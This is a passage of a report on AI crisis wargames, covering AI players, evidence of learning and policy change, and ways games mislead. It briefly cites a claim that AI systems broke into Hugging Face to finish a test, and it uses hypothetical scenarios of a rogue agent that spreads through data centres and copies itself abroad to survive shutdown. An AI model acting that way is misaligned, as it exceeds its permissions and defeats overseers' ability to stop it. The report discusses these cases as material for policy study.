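Confidentiality may rule out the best models. League and Dawson point out that an organisation can avoid some security problems by running a model on its own computers, but then it cannot use the most advanced commercial systems. Even in an unclassified game, legislators may object to a technology company processing a record of their mistakes.

### Does it matter that a model is not a person?

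Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix game as a professional does. People arrive with grudges against the facilitator and preferences among the other players, and they forget things in ways that researchers would find hard to reproduce. They also understand that the survival of soldiers or governments is at stake in the story, whereas a model, in Cohen's view, just tries to produce the best output. Cohen adds that systems that broke into Hugging Face to complete a test can hardly be relied on to respect the spirit of a game or keep its discussions confidential.

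Panda and Reddie reach a similar conclusion from their definition of a wargame as a way to study human judgement. They call a game played only by models a "category error" because it produces information about models. League and Dawson partly disagree. They expect governments to make more decisions with AI advice, so a game without AI would leave out part of how those decisions are made. They also think critics should compare AI players with real human players, whose backgrounds and moods vary in ways no experiment can fully control.

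Cohen is writing about professional games that analyse how people will behave, and the objection is strong for those games. If NATO planners used the George Mason game to estimate how Russia would respond to a boarding, they could end up preparing for a more restrained Russia than the real one, because the AI's restraint came at least partly from a penalty in its instructions.

The objection is weaker for a teaching game. The attachés had to argue about law, publicity and alliance unity whether or not Moscow would really have made those moves, and the 15 people in the room already provided plenty of odd human behavior. Epstein also cites a survey that Epstein co-wrote, in which 16 experts on crisis exercises agreed that clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing are important but did not call realism essential.

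A teaching game can still teach something false. Officials who play several times against a patient, orderly Russia may come to expect Russia to behave that way. Beginners are also less likely than experts to notice a treaty provision that the AI has invented. Organisers of teaching games can worry less about whether the AI predicts the adversary correctly, but they need to check its facts more carefully.

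Cohen's objection is much weaker when the scenario's adversary is an AI. A language model that took over Steven Adler's role in the AI Futures exercise would not need to imitate human grudges or forgetfulness. It might still repeat familiar stories about rogue machines, much as France kept invading Russia in League and Dawson's games. The organisers could check for this by varying the situation in test games and seeing whether the model's plan changes.

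Sponsors should ask for a safety case before they use a game with AI players or judges to inform a real plan. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If an AI plays Russia, the safety case would include its full instructions, the results of repeated games with more than one model, and a comparison with experts playing the same role. Outsiders should be able to audit the records, and the organisers should say which decisions the results cannot support. A two-hour teaching game needs much less. A facilitator can read each AI message before the players do and correct any missed errors in the debrief.

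## Do policymakers learn from playing, and does policy change?

Players usually enjoy crisis simulations, and studies of educational games, mostly with students, have measured modest gains in knowledge and motivation straight after play. Organisers of AI games have published very little about what their players learned. The best-known claims that a game changed government policy rest largely on the fact that the policy came after the game.

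Enjoying a game, learning from it, changing one's mind and changing policy are separate outcomes, and each needs its own evidence. A minister might enjoy a game but learn nothing from it, or learn how an open-weight model spreads without changing their mind about regulating it. A minister who does change their mind might still fail to persuade the finance ministry.

| Outcome | Convincing evidence | What AI crisis games mostly offer |
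|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Ratings from nearly all players, including the bored ones | Organisers' statements that players were satisfied |
| Knowledge | The same test before and after, and a comparison group that learned another way | Facilitators' impressions |
| Beliefs and intentions | Answers before play, just after it and months later, with a comparison group | Facilitators' impressions and individual testimony |
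| Decisions | Records of what officials planned before the game and why they changed it | Lists of what players asked for during the game |

### What AI games have measured

The early evidence from Intelligence Rising is about enjoyment. Avin and colleagues reported in 2020 that satisfaction "appears high", that most players wanted to play again and that many wanted to read more about the subject. These results are useful to organisers, since bored officials won't come back or recommend the game to colleagues, but they don't show that anyone learned anything.

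The team has collected better data. According to CSER, it surveys players before and after the game, observes them during play and asks the facilitator for an assessment. In June 2024 Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, said it had not formally published its evaluations, which go back to 2019. It was preparing a paper on whether the game changes players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. In October 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described that work as forthcoming. The charity lists government AI policy teams among its clients, so its surveys may include answers from the officials other organisers most want to reach.

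Gruetzemacher and colleagues report what they label as the facilitators' impressions. The facilitators were surprised that players' beliefs could change so much. Players often arrived fairly confident about how AI would develop and left less sure. During the game, their worries tended to shift from privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms to catastrophic risks. Playing a rival also seemed to help people better understand that rival's constraints.

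The game's purpose makes these changes hard to interpret. CSER says the game aims to make radically transformative AI feel more plausible, especially to policy teams in government and companies. The designers also chose its fast pace so that players would conclude that real AI might outpace their expectations. If players conclude this, the game has succeeded as persuasion, but their new belief is only as accurate as the designers' assumption. That assumption held up well, since the designers later found the accelerated pace closer to reality than their own forecasts. Players didn't accept everything in the game, and often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future.

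Other AI exercises offer less evidence. Adler's account of the AI Futures exercise is one player's testimony. RAND's notetakers record the capabilities and plans that players want, so Smith and colleagues can show what officials asked for but not whether they understood AI better afterwards.

Researchers have measured more in classrooms than among policymakers. *Transformational Games* describes two games about bias in AI-generated images. Among the teenagers who played them, the share who considered AI bias harmful rose from 44 to 81 per cent. The games set out to teach this, and the teenagers answered soon after playing, so the result shows that they absorbed the message but not how long they remembered it.

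Cybersecurity exercises are closer to a government crisis. *EduSOC* (2026) tested a 90-minute simulation in which small groups investigated security alerts and dealt with AI characters. Fifty students from three university classes answered ten knowledge questions before and after the simulation, and also rated their confidence. Measuring both is sensible because a player can become more confident without learning anything. A ten-question test would fit into a two-hour game for officials, though the questions would have to suit people who know government better than computer security.

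Some researchers think factual tests measure the wrong thing. *AEGIS* (2026), which covers large cyber-defence exercises, argues that a simulation should build "mental models", the understanding people draw on when they have to act. That seems right for crisis games, where a player needs to see how a shutdown would affect hospitals more than to remember a definition. But *AEGIS* measures "perceived learning", the players' own sense that their understanding has improved, which may be mistaken. A better test would be to give a new crisis to both players and people who hadn't played, and have independent experts compare their plans.

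Very small samples are also common. *AgentBnB* (2025) tested a browser-based cybersecurity exercise on four graduate volunteers, two with no experience in the subject. Each played alone for about an hour, then filled in a questionnaire. A trial like this can reveal confusing instructions but can't show whether people learn.

### Why a comparison group matters

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) shows how a before-and-after test can mislead when it has no control group. It examined whether interactive simulations help people think critically about AI. On fairness, the average score of people who used the simulation rose from 0.47 to 0.77, but the two control groups' scores also rose, from 0.39 to 0.75 and from 0.41 to 0.70.

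On this topic, people improved about as much without the interactive version. They may have learned from the other materials or become familiar with the questions. Most evaluations of crisis games have no control group, so readers can't tell how much of the gain would have happened without the game.

### The World Climate study

The largest study of a comparable policy game is *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018). It surveyed 2,042 players of World Climate, a role-play of the United Nations climate talks, across 39 sessions in eight countries. The players ranged from schoolchildren to business executives.

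Players join one of six delegations, such as China or the European Union, and receive a two-page briefing. They negotiate emissions cuts, and a facilitator enters their pledges into a computer model called C-ROADS. The model shows the resulting warming within about a second. In the researchers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short of the target. Players ask why, then negotiate again. A session lasts between an hour and a half and three hours.

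Participants answered one survey before the session and another after it, each within a few minutes to several days of the session. Only 858 people (42 per cent) supplied a usable pair of responses.

| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that humans cause climate change | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide accumulates | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Knowledge of climate impacts (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
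| Sense of urgency (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the spread of people's answers. Rooney-Varga and colleagues count 0.3 as small and 0.5 as medium, so these effects are small. The gain in understanding of accumulation is arguably the most impressive, because many educated adults wrongly think that holding emissions steady would stop carbon dioxide from building up. But half the participants still got this wrong after a session that had demonstrated it.

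Participants' intentions, measured before and after the game, rose by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The university's publicity made the effect sound larger. MIT Sloan's *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018) reported that 81 per cent of participants had become more motivated to combat climate change. That figure comes from a question in the second survey that asked people to judge their own change, and half of those who reported an increase said it was only "a little".

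#### Who changed, and why

Participants who started in the lowest third on a measure improved a great deal, with effect sizes between 0.61 and 0.86, while those in the highest third didn't improve. Rooney-Varga and colleagues explain this as a ceiling effect, since people who already score near the maximum have little room to rise. Part of the difference is probably regression to the mean. People who score unusually low on one survey tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if nothing has happened in between, and unusually high scorers tend to drop, as the top third did slightly on every measure. Regression can't explain why the overall averages rose, but it makes the game look more effective for low scorers than it was.

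The game also seemed to work across political lines. About 40 per cent of the American participants opposed government regulation of markets, a view that researchers have linked to climate change denial. The share of this group who knew that humans cause climate change rose from 65 to about 82 per cent, compared with 86 to 91 per cent among supporters of regulation. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups afterwards, but they used a very strict threshold because they were running 104 statistical tests. The remaining nine-point gap would have been significant under the usual threshold. The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants legislators from both parties to play, because opponents of regulation gained at least as much as supporters.

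Participants whose sense of urgency or hope increased also tended to report a stronger intention to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to that intention. Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this as evidence that feelings motivate people more than information does. However, they measured everything in the same two surveys, so they can't show that the feelings came before the intention to act.

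If the finding holds for AI, a frightening game could make officials keen to act without teaching them what to do. World Climate at least uses a model that reproduces the climate record since 1850, but no AI game has a comparable model.

#### What the study leaves open

The World Climate study had no comparison group, so a lecture might have produced similar gains, though Rooney-Varga and colleagues cite research suggesting that lectures on climate change have little impact. Answering the first survey might also have prompted participants to pay attention to the topics it covered. More than half had chosen to attend a climate event or course, but the results were similar among the 44 per cent who were required to play as part of an unrelated course or programme.

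The study also measured only what people said they intended to do. Rooney-Varga and colleagues leave it to later research to find out whether anyone followed through.

### Controlled studies, and whether students resemble officials

Studies with comparison groups have found modest benefits and some null results. *A meta-analysis of the cognitive and motivational effects of serious games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) combined 39 studies that compared educational games with ordinary teaching. Games were better for learning (effect size 0.29) and retention (0.36), but were not significantly more motivating. Players learned more when they had several sessions and when teachers combined the game with other instruction. Policymakers usually get one session, which makes the briefing and debrief more important.

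Role-play in politics classes is closer to a crisis simulation, and its benefit is less certain. Raymond (2010), in *Do Role-Playing Simulations Generate Measurable and Meaningful Outcomes?*, compared international relations students who took part in a simulation with others who didn't, and found no significant improvement in exam scores. An exam might miss some of what a simulation teaches, such as how hard it is to hold an alliance together, but organisers who claim this should say how else that learning could be detected.

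These results probably apply only partly to officials. Officials forget things and become overconfident just as students do, and neither group has managed a crisis caused by runaway AI. But a senior official already knows how ministries quarrel, and so has less to learn about that from a game. Students can easily report on a form that they now want stricter AI regulation, while a senior official has more to lose by changing their mind, particularly after defending a policy in public.

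Officials can also act on what they learn, which most students can't, so even a small change in a minister's priorities could matter more than a large change in a student's test score. Classroom studies can't measure that effect, and people usually look to history for evidence about decisions.

### Proud Prophet, 1983

Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon wargame about a conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Rautenbach (2025) writes in *Play to prevent* that the game shocked the participants and helped move American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

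The political scientist Paul Bracken, who took part, gives a fuller account in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). He says the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, John Vessey, secretly made the American decisions. In the game, NATO used a few nuclear weapons to signal its resolve, the Soviet side responded with a much larger attack, and half a billion people died in the first exchanges. Bracken says officials then quietly dropped several ideas about limited nuclear war.

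This is the most plausible of the three cases in one respect, because the people who supposedly learned the lesson had the power to act on it. Weinberger was the defence secretary, and he didn't have to rely on a report of the game.

The timing is weaker evidence of the game's influence than it looks. President Reagan had already said in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. That November, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, and Reagan later learned of their fear. Any of these could have changed how the administration talked about nuclear war. The shift was also far from complete, since NATO's formal strategy kept the option of limited nuclear use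 until the end of the Cold War.

The Pentagon has released its after-action report on Proud Prophet only with heavy redactions. To establish that the game influenced policy, a historian would want a memo in which Weinberger or his staff cited it as a reason for changing a war plan. Without such a memo, the claim depends mainly on participants' recollections. Those are worth taking seriously, but people who lived through an alarming game may well remember it as a turning point even if it wasn't one.

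### Dark Winter, 2001

Dark Winter's link to policy change is better documented, but the change also has a stronger alternative explanation. On 22 and 23 June 2001, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three partner organisations ran an exercise at Andrews Air Force Base about a smallpox attack on the United States. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. The country had about 12 million usable doses of vaccine, which ran out during the exercise.

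The organisers of Dark Winter wanted it to change policy. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) says the exercise was meant to raise awareness among senior national security experts and improve prevention and response. Players and organisers described it to Congress in the summer of 2001. Randall Larsen, one of its designers, has said that on 20 September he briefed Vice-President Dick Cheney on biological attacks.

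In October, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said he wanted enough vaccine for every American, and in November his department signed a contract to buy 155 million doses.

But the government had begun buying smallpox vaccine before Dark Winter was played. In September 2000, the Centers for Disease Control ordered 40 million doses of a new vaccine, with the first deliveries due in 2004. The 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters that killed five people both came between the exercise and the much larger order. After those attacks, the government would plausibly have bought smallpox vaccine even if nobody had played Dark Winter.

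The exercise may still have affected what the government bought. The letters contained anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person, yet officials spent heavily on a vaccine against smallpox, which does. Dark Winter had given them a vivid example of why smallpox might be worse and how quickly 12 million doses would run out. It is more believable that the game influenced the purchase than that it caused it. An AI exercise might work in the same way, mattering little until a real incident made officials look for a plan and turn to the one they had practised.

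### The House China committee's Taiwan exercise, 2023

In April 2023, members of the House select committee on China played a wargame about Taiwan. They acted as advisers to the president, while specialists from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, played China. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, said afterwards that the game showed the need to "arm Taiwan to the teeth" before a crisis began.

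On 24 May, about five weeks later, the committee adopted recommendations called *Ten for Taiwan*. They included clearing the backlog of weapons Taiwan had ordered, buying more long-range missiles, strengthening American bases in the region and working with allies on economic sanctions. In December, Congress passed a defence bill that set up a training programme for Taiwan's forces and called for closer cooperation with them on cybersecurity.

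The sequence of events was short and public, and the recommendations match the problems members faced in the game, but most of the ideas were older. Gallagher had called for arming Taiwan "to the teeth" after visiting the island in February. In January, CSIS had published the results of 24 runs of its own Taiwan wargame and recommended buying more long-range anti-ship missiles. Congress had authorised billions of dollars in military aid for Taiwan the previous December, before the select committee existed.

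A committee led by somebody with these views would probably have published similar recommendations without the game. The game might still have brought members together, raised the priority of an item or convinced someone who had doubts about the cost. Adopted recommendations can't show any of this, because they don't record what each member thought beforehand. The game also gave the chairman a good story to tell reporters, which can help a policy even if its supporters learned nothing new.

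### How organisers could find out

An organiser could test for learning with little extra equipment by having half of a group of officials play the game in spring and the other half in autumn. In spring, the second half would get a briefing of the same length on the same subject. Everyone would answer the same questions before the spring session, immediately after it and three months later. Because officials would be assigned to the halves at random, any lasting difference between them would probably come from the game, and everyone would still get to play.

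This needs more players than most organisers have. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, close to what Wouters and colleagues found, each half would need about 175 people. Players in the same session also influence one another, so their answers are less informative than those of people questioned separately. Assuming this influence is fairly mild, each half would need about 280 people, or 22 sessions of 13. RAND has run hundreds of games and could manage this over a year or two. An organiser with a single session for a dozen legislators should report what the legislators said without claiming an average effect.

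The researchers should also record each player's role. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people interpreted the same material differently depending on the role they were given. Someone who played the head of an AI company may leave with more sympathy for companies while a player in an opposing role leaves with less, and an average would hide both changes.

The most useful way to test whether a game changes decisions is to have each office write down beforehand what it already plans to do about the subject, how much it intends to spend and what it considers unnecessary. This costs almost nothing. Six months later, someone outside the organising team would compare that note with what the office had done and ask the officials why anything had changed. If the House committee had written such a note before its Taiwan exercise, readers could tell which of the ten recommendations were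 new.

Officials may also learn a lot and still not act. After 43 games, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising concluded that information and lobbying are not enough to change how governments and companies handle AI, and that the incentives of those governments and companies must change too. An official might leave a game convinced that the country needs a plan for shutting down infected data centres, then return to an office with no budget for one. Interviewers should therefore ask in the follow-up what prevented officials from acting.

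## How can a simulation mislead its players?

An official can learn a great deal from a game, but some of it may be false. Researchers were arguing about this risk long before games about AI existed.

### Levine against Schelling

In 1964, three RAND researchers debated crisis games in drafts they circulated through the internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (A Horse of Peas, 2007). Robert Levine criticized the games, and Thomas Schelling and William Jones defended them. Levine still found the debate relevant in 1991 and republished all of it as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

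Levine worried that players come to see a plausible scenario as a probable one because they have lived through it and not the alternatives. He called the scenarios "ersatz history", since they are far removed from present events, and the players "ersatz people", since they differ from the leaders they represent. He thought these substitutes biased games so much that the games were poor even at producing hypotheses. He added that if a result is worded so that a reader could take it for a policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read" (quoted in A Horse of Peas).

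These objections apply to different claims drawn from AI games. The first applies to claims about how likely a loss of control is. Most runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise end in superintelligence, and a congressional staff member who watches this happen over four hours may leave thinking superintelligence is more likely, even though the organisers chose the game's pace. The objection that players only stand in for real decision-makers applies to predictions of behaviour. In Intelligence Rising, no leading team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, but none of those players had a board, lawyers or engineers who might resign.

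Schelling defended games with at least two separate groups of decision-makers who don't know each other's plans. He argued that one analyst, or one team working together, cannot produce the bluffs, threats and misunderstandings that arise between real people in such games. He also compared a scenario writer to someone who hides a face in a drawing. The artist can't stop seeing the face, so he can find out how obvious it is only by showing the drawing to somebody else. In the best-known version of his argument, from a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), Schelling wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

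RAND later saw the kind of misunderstanding Schelling had in mind. *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis* (Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues, 1987) reports on two games used to study agreements meant to reassure rival states. The players tended to focus on their own beliefs and ignore evidence about the other side's intentions.

Many AI games fall outside Schelling's definition. Everyone in Robot Insurgency is on the same side, so the game cannot show Washington and Beijing misreading each other, as Intelligence Rising can with its rival teams and secret actions. But the argument about the hidden face also holds for a single team. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups noticed that the AI agents had probably compromised the networks its plans relied on, and RAND's designers could hardly have learned from rereading their own scenario that the other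 three would miss this.

Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by proposing to start from current news and add only future equipment, since quarrels like the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus tend to last. He admitted the method was imperfect but thought others were worse, such as refighting the last war. RAND's AI games use much the same method, although future equipment is the hardest part to predict when the subject is AI.

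A game that RAND played six times in 1962 gives some evidence on how such guesses turn out. In the game, called SAFE, two sides planned American and Soviet forces for the next ten years. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compared the plans with what the two countries built. Unforeseen changes in policy and technology were among the main reasons the plans went wrong. This supports Levine's doubts about invented history, but it does not test Schelling's kind of game, because SAFE had no role-play and its organisers wanted orientation, not a forecast.

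Schelling seems to have been right that games help players find possibilities, and Levine that games don't show how likely those possibilities are. A player may think of a move that no official has considered, but the game gives no reason to think the move is likely. Unfortunately, players remember the move along with a sense that it is likely.

### A scenario that assumes the danger

In *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), staff at CNA and the US Naval War College later catalogued the ways games fail, drawing on their own experience of professional military games. Most of these faults also occur in games about AI. One is a design that produces the same outcome whatever the players do.

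Scenario writers can fix a simulation's outcome without intending to. According to A Horse of Peas, RAND scenario expert H. A. DeWeerd observed in 1974 that people often write scenarios backward, choosing the crisis they want and then filling in the events that lead to it. This does no harm in a fire drill, because the purpose is to teach staff where the exits are. An AI game written this way can likewise show how officials respond to a rogue agent, but it contains no evidence that rogue agents are likely, and its players don't see the many strange network faults that turn out to have ordinary causes.

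An organiser can write a version of the game in which the crisis has an innocent cause, and not tell players which version they are playing. Epstein suggests that AI evaluators show, before the first run, that the other path is reachable, and the same check would suit games. A test group could try to reach a peaceful ending, and if it can't, the designers need to change the rules or stop reporting the disaster as a finding. This check takes one rehearsal and works well against a fixed ending. It doesn't help with the choice of subject, since officials who play three games about AI and none about pandemics may still come to think AI is the more urgent problem.

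### Players who resemble one another

In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both ran what became known as the Cold War Games to try to understand nuclear war. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. A general who had seen only one division's games would have got a very different impression of how a crisis unfolds from one who had seen only the other's. The two divisions used different games as well as different players, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the difference in results.

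AI games have a similar problem. Officials who already care about AI accept the invitations, and two-thirds of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts. Weuve and colleagues think a former ambassador could reasonably play the President but a junior naval lieutenant could not, partly because people playing above their experience revert to the level they know. So a junior analyst playing the Treasury secretary may spend the game on network security.

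Players also can't easily notice what expertise their group lacks. In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2009) applies the psychological finding that people can be "unskilled and unaware of it" to military officers. A group in which no one understands electricity grids may confidently order a shutdown without realizing that it lacks the knowledge to make that decision.

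Organisers can spread the experts across groups and state in the report what each group lacked. Both steps are easy and make the results easier to interpret. Organisers can also invite people who think the subject is overblown, but this is less reliable because a minister who thinks AI risk is nonsense has little reason to attend.

### An umpire who steers

Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that designers wrongly treat umpires, who decide what every action achieves, as impartial controllers when they are really the dominant players. In his view, the usual methods of adjudication become unreliable when a problem is new, with little experience or data to draw on, and when the aim is to explore the problem rather than to teach officers about one that experts already understand. Both conditions apply to an exploratory game about runaway AI.

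Steering is often accidental. In an essay in *Wargame Pathologies*, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College describes the "hand wave", in which an umpire lets something work without checking that it could. His example is a Marine brigade that joins up with its stored equipment at sea, although nobody has demonstrated this. An umpire could easily do the same when players say that the government takes the data centres offline.

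Rubel also criticises skipping time. Organisers have the players for a fixed number of hours, so they jump ahead to the part they care about. The umpire then has to assume what the players would have decided in between, which makes the game partly the umpire's story. Rubel was writing about military games that last days or weeks, whereas a single turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years.

To address the hand wave, Rubel would have umpires write down the main assumption behind each ruling. A note such as "assumed all operators obey within an hour" takes ten seconds to write and lets an analyst reject any conclusion that depends on that assumption. To deal with skipped time, he suggests ending a game early and starting the next one where it stopped. This is sensible for a war college but won't work for ministers, because they won't come back for repeated sessions.

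Downes-Martin's other proposal is more useful for ministers. He thinks designers are wrong to make the players' decisions the main output of a game, and according to Epstein he would use the reasoning behind those decisions instead. Suppose a minister orders a shutdown because she believes every hospital has a week of generator fuel. The organisers can check that belief the next day, even if the umpire ruled badly on the shutdown. This works better for the first turn than for later ones, when players are already reasoning from the umpire's rulings.

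Epstein also mentions a British defence handbook that recommends rotating umpires. But few people can umpire an AI crisis, and using a language model instead leads to the inconsistent rulings described earlier.

### One run remembered as a forecast

Rubel calls wargames "synthetic military history". Players may remember the one history they lived through as what would really happen. Weuve and colleagues say that a game yields issues to investigate, not lessons, and they single out "game validated the concept" as a bad conclusion. They also warn that sponsors lose patience, so the quick summary written just after play becomes the only analysis.

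It is easy to word the report carefully. It can state a fact about the game, such as "One group waited two days and lost control of the agents", instead of the sort of general claim Levine feared, such as "delay leads to loss of control". But the wording has no effect on the players, who will tell the story to colleagues long before the report is out.

It would probably help more to replay the last turn from the same position, with a new roll of the dice or a different response from the opponent. Players who have seen the same decision end well and badly will find it harder to treat either ending as inevitable. The replay might take half an hour, which is a lot of a two-hour game, and players still couldn't tell from two endings how often each would happen.

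### Technical assumptions that players cannot check

Rubel's college once used a computer model, the Rand Strategic Assessment System, to decide the results of moves in a large student game. The players commanding the friendly air forces kept complaining about their results. The staff eventually found that the program gave those aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. The rule dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and no later update had changed it.

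The staff found this error because some players knew what the aircraft could do and complained. Few ministers know enough about AI agents to notice a similar error, so they can draw the wrong lesson from a simulation built on a wrong assumption.

Suppose that in a simulation, an AI agent has spread through a country's data centres. Ministers can shut them all down, at a cost of $40 billion in lost output. Or they can spend $5 billion isolating the worst-affected ones and leave the rest running, but the agent then does another $100 billion of damage before engineers remove it. The designers assume the agent has no copies elsewhere, so a full shutdown ends the crisis. The players leave wanting shutdown switches and the legal power to use them quickly.

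Now the designers change one assumption, so that the agent has copied itself to machines abroad, which a domestic shutdown does not affect. The shutdown also turns off the AI systems that were helping the defenders, so the agent causes $150 billion in damage instead of $100 billion.

| Ministers' choice | Total cost if a shutdown stops the agent | Total cost if the agent survives abroad |
|---|---|---|
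| Shut down every data centre | $40 billion | $190 billion |
| Isolate the worst-affected ones | $105 billion | $105 billion |

Players in the second version leave convinced that the government should protect its defenders' computing power and be slow to use the switch. The first group learns the opposite, though each lesson is sensible given the game that group played.

The real decision depends on the probability *p* that a shutdown would work. The expected cost of a shutdown, in billions of dollars, is 40 + 150 × (1 − *p*), which is below 105 only if *p* is greater than about 57 per cent. Neither game contains any evidence about *p*, so a government would have to ask engineers.

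The organisers could list the five or six most important technical assumptions on one page and go through it in the debrief with an expert who disputes some of them. Players could then say which assumption, if changed, would reverse their decision. The list can only include assumptions the designers remember making. It would have missed the rule about night flying, so an outside specialist also needs to look through the rules or the code.

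Errors that players notice can also make them distrust the accurate parts of a simulation. In another game Rubel describes, the umpires fell behind, and enemy units that the players had destroyed stayed on the shared electronic map. The commanders stopped trusting the map altogether. A minister who spots one impossible hack in an AI scenario may likewise dismiss the sensible parts.

### Sponsors and designers with a policy to promote

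Weuve and colleagues call a game "healthy" if it meets its objectives, and they accept that winning support for a doctrine can be a realistic objective. By that standard, a game funded by an AI company to persuade legislators that regulation is futile would be healthy if it persuaded them. Weuve and colleagues do warn that a healthy game can have "noxious side effects".

*The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) explains how a game can mislead its players without anybody setting out to cheat. It borrows three risk factors that David Goodstein of Caltech found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment exactly. Downes-Martin thinks all three may be present in any game about an important national-security issue. Many people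 who commission AI games already hold firm views about AI, and no two groups play alike.

Downes-Martin recommends that the sponsor not control the money for a game. Before designing anything, the director should also interview the sponsor in person for about an hour, asking what the sponsor wants, why, and why the sponsor doesn't have it already. The last question tends to bring out hidden agendas and earlier failed attempts. A sponsor's staff once told him the sponsor's top objective, and the sponsor then flatly contradicted them. If a senior person insists on changing the game during play, the director should record the change and its likely effect in the report. Downes-Martin had watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game midway and seriously damage the results.

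Independent funding would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but few organisers can get it because most AI games depend on clients or donors. Rubel doubts that the underlying problem can be solved while careers and large budgets are at stake. He suggests a "wargaming inspector general" to observe and criticise major military games, but AI games have no such inspector.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. CSIS's article on generative AI points out that it is not always clear who pays for a wargame. An organiser can say in the invitation who paid, which AI policies the funders and designers favour, and what the funders asked to change. Readers can then be suspicious of results that suit the funders or designers. Disclosure works less well on the players, who are unlikely to be thinking about the funder while they respond to a simulated attack on the power grid. It also doesn't show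 which of the game's assumptions the sponsor's interest affected.

A stronger safeguard would be to let people with opposing views each write the technical assumptions for one version. If an AI company wrote one and a group campaigning for a pause in AI development wrote the other, legislators who played both would see which conclusions were the same in both. This would take twice as long, and the two sides would have to agree on everything else.

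### Experimental wargaming

Researchers can test some of these influences with an experimental wargame. They run a game many times in versions that differ in one feature, and assign players to the versions at random. Rautenbach recommends this method for studying AI in nuclear command. One version might give players an AI adviser, while the other would not. With enough groups, a consistent difference between the versions is probably due to the adviser.

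Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a RAND crisis game that they could rerun with important variables changed, and included a system for recording play. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) describes a game about new technology and nuclear threats that researchers ran around the world for two years to compare behaviour across countries. Players from government, the military, industry and universities acted as a national security cabinet. The comparison is weaker than an experiment because researchers cannot randomly assign players a nationality.

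An experiment that randomly assigns groups to two versions of a game can show that a feature changed how players of that kind acted in that game. It could find, for instance, that groups with an AI adviser order a shutdown sooner. It can't show that a real cabinet would do the same, or that an earlier shutdown is wise. If both versions contain the same false assumption about the AI agent, random assignment won't correct it.

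Researchers also have to simplify the game so they can run it often and trace cause and effect. Rautenbach compares a good experimental game to chess, in which strict rules leave room for creativity. The comparison is only partly fair, because the rules of chess also prevent players from inventing new kinds of moves.

Finding enough senior players is the hardest part. Each group produces only one decision, however many people are in it. Suppose half of the groups without an AI adviser order a shutdown, and four-fifths of the groups with one do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 39 groups in each version. At ten players a group, that is 780 people, more than the 535 voting members of Congress. SIGNAL avoided this problem by recruiting members of the public online.

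With very few groups, even a perfect split between the two versions is weak evidence. If two of four groups have the adviser and two of the four order a shutdown, chance alone would put both shutdowns in the same version one time in three. With eight groups, four in each version, and four shutdowns, a perfect split would happen by chance only one time in 35. An organiser with eight groups can therefore detect a very large effect, but would probably miss one of ordinary size.

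As a practical compromise, researchers can run the experiment with staff and mid-level officials, who are easier to recruit, and then have senior officials play each version once or twice. The senior officials' games are too few to measure an effect, but if a deputy secretary refuses the shutdown for a reason that none of the staff groups raised, the researchers have grounds to doubt that their result applies to deputy secretaries.
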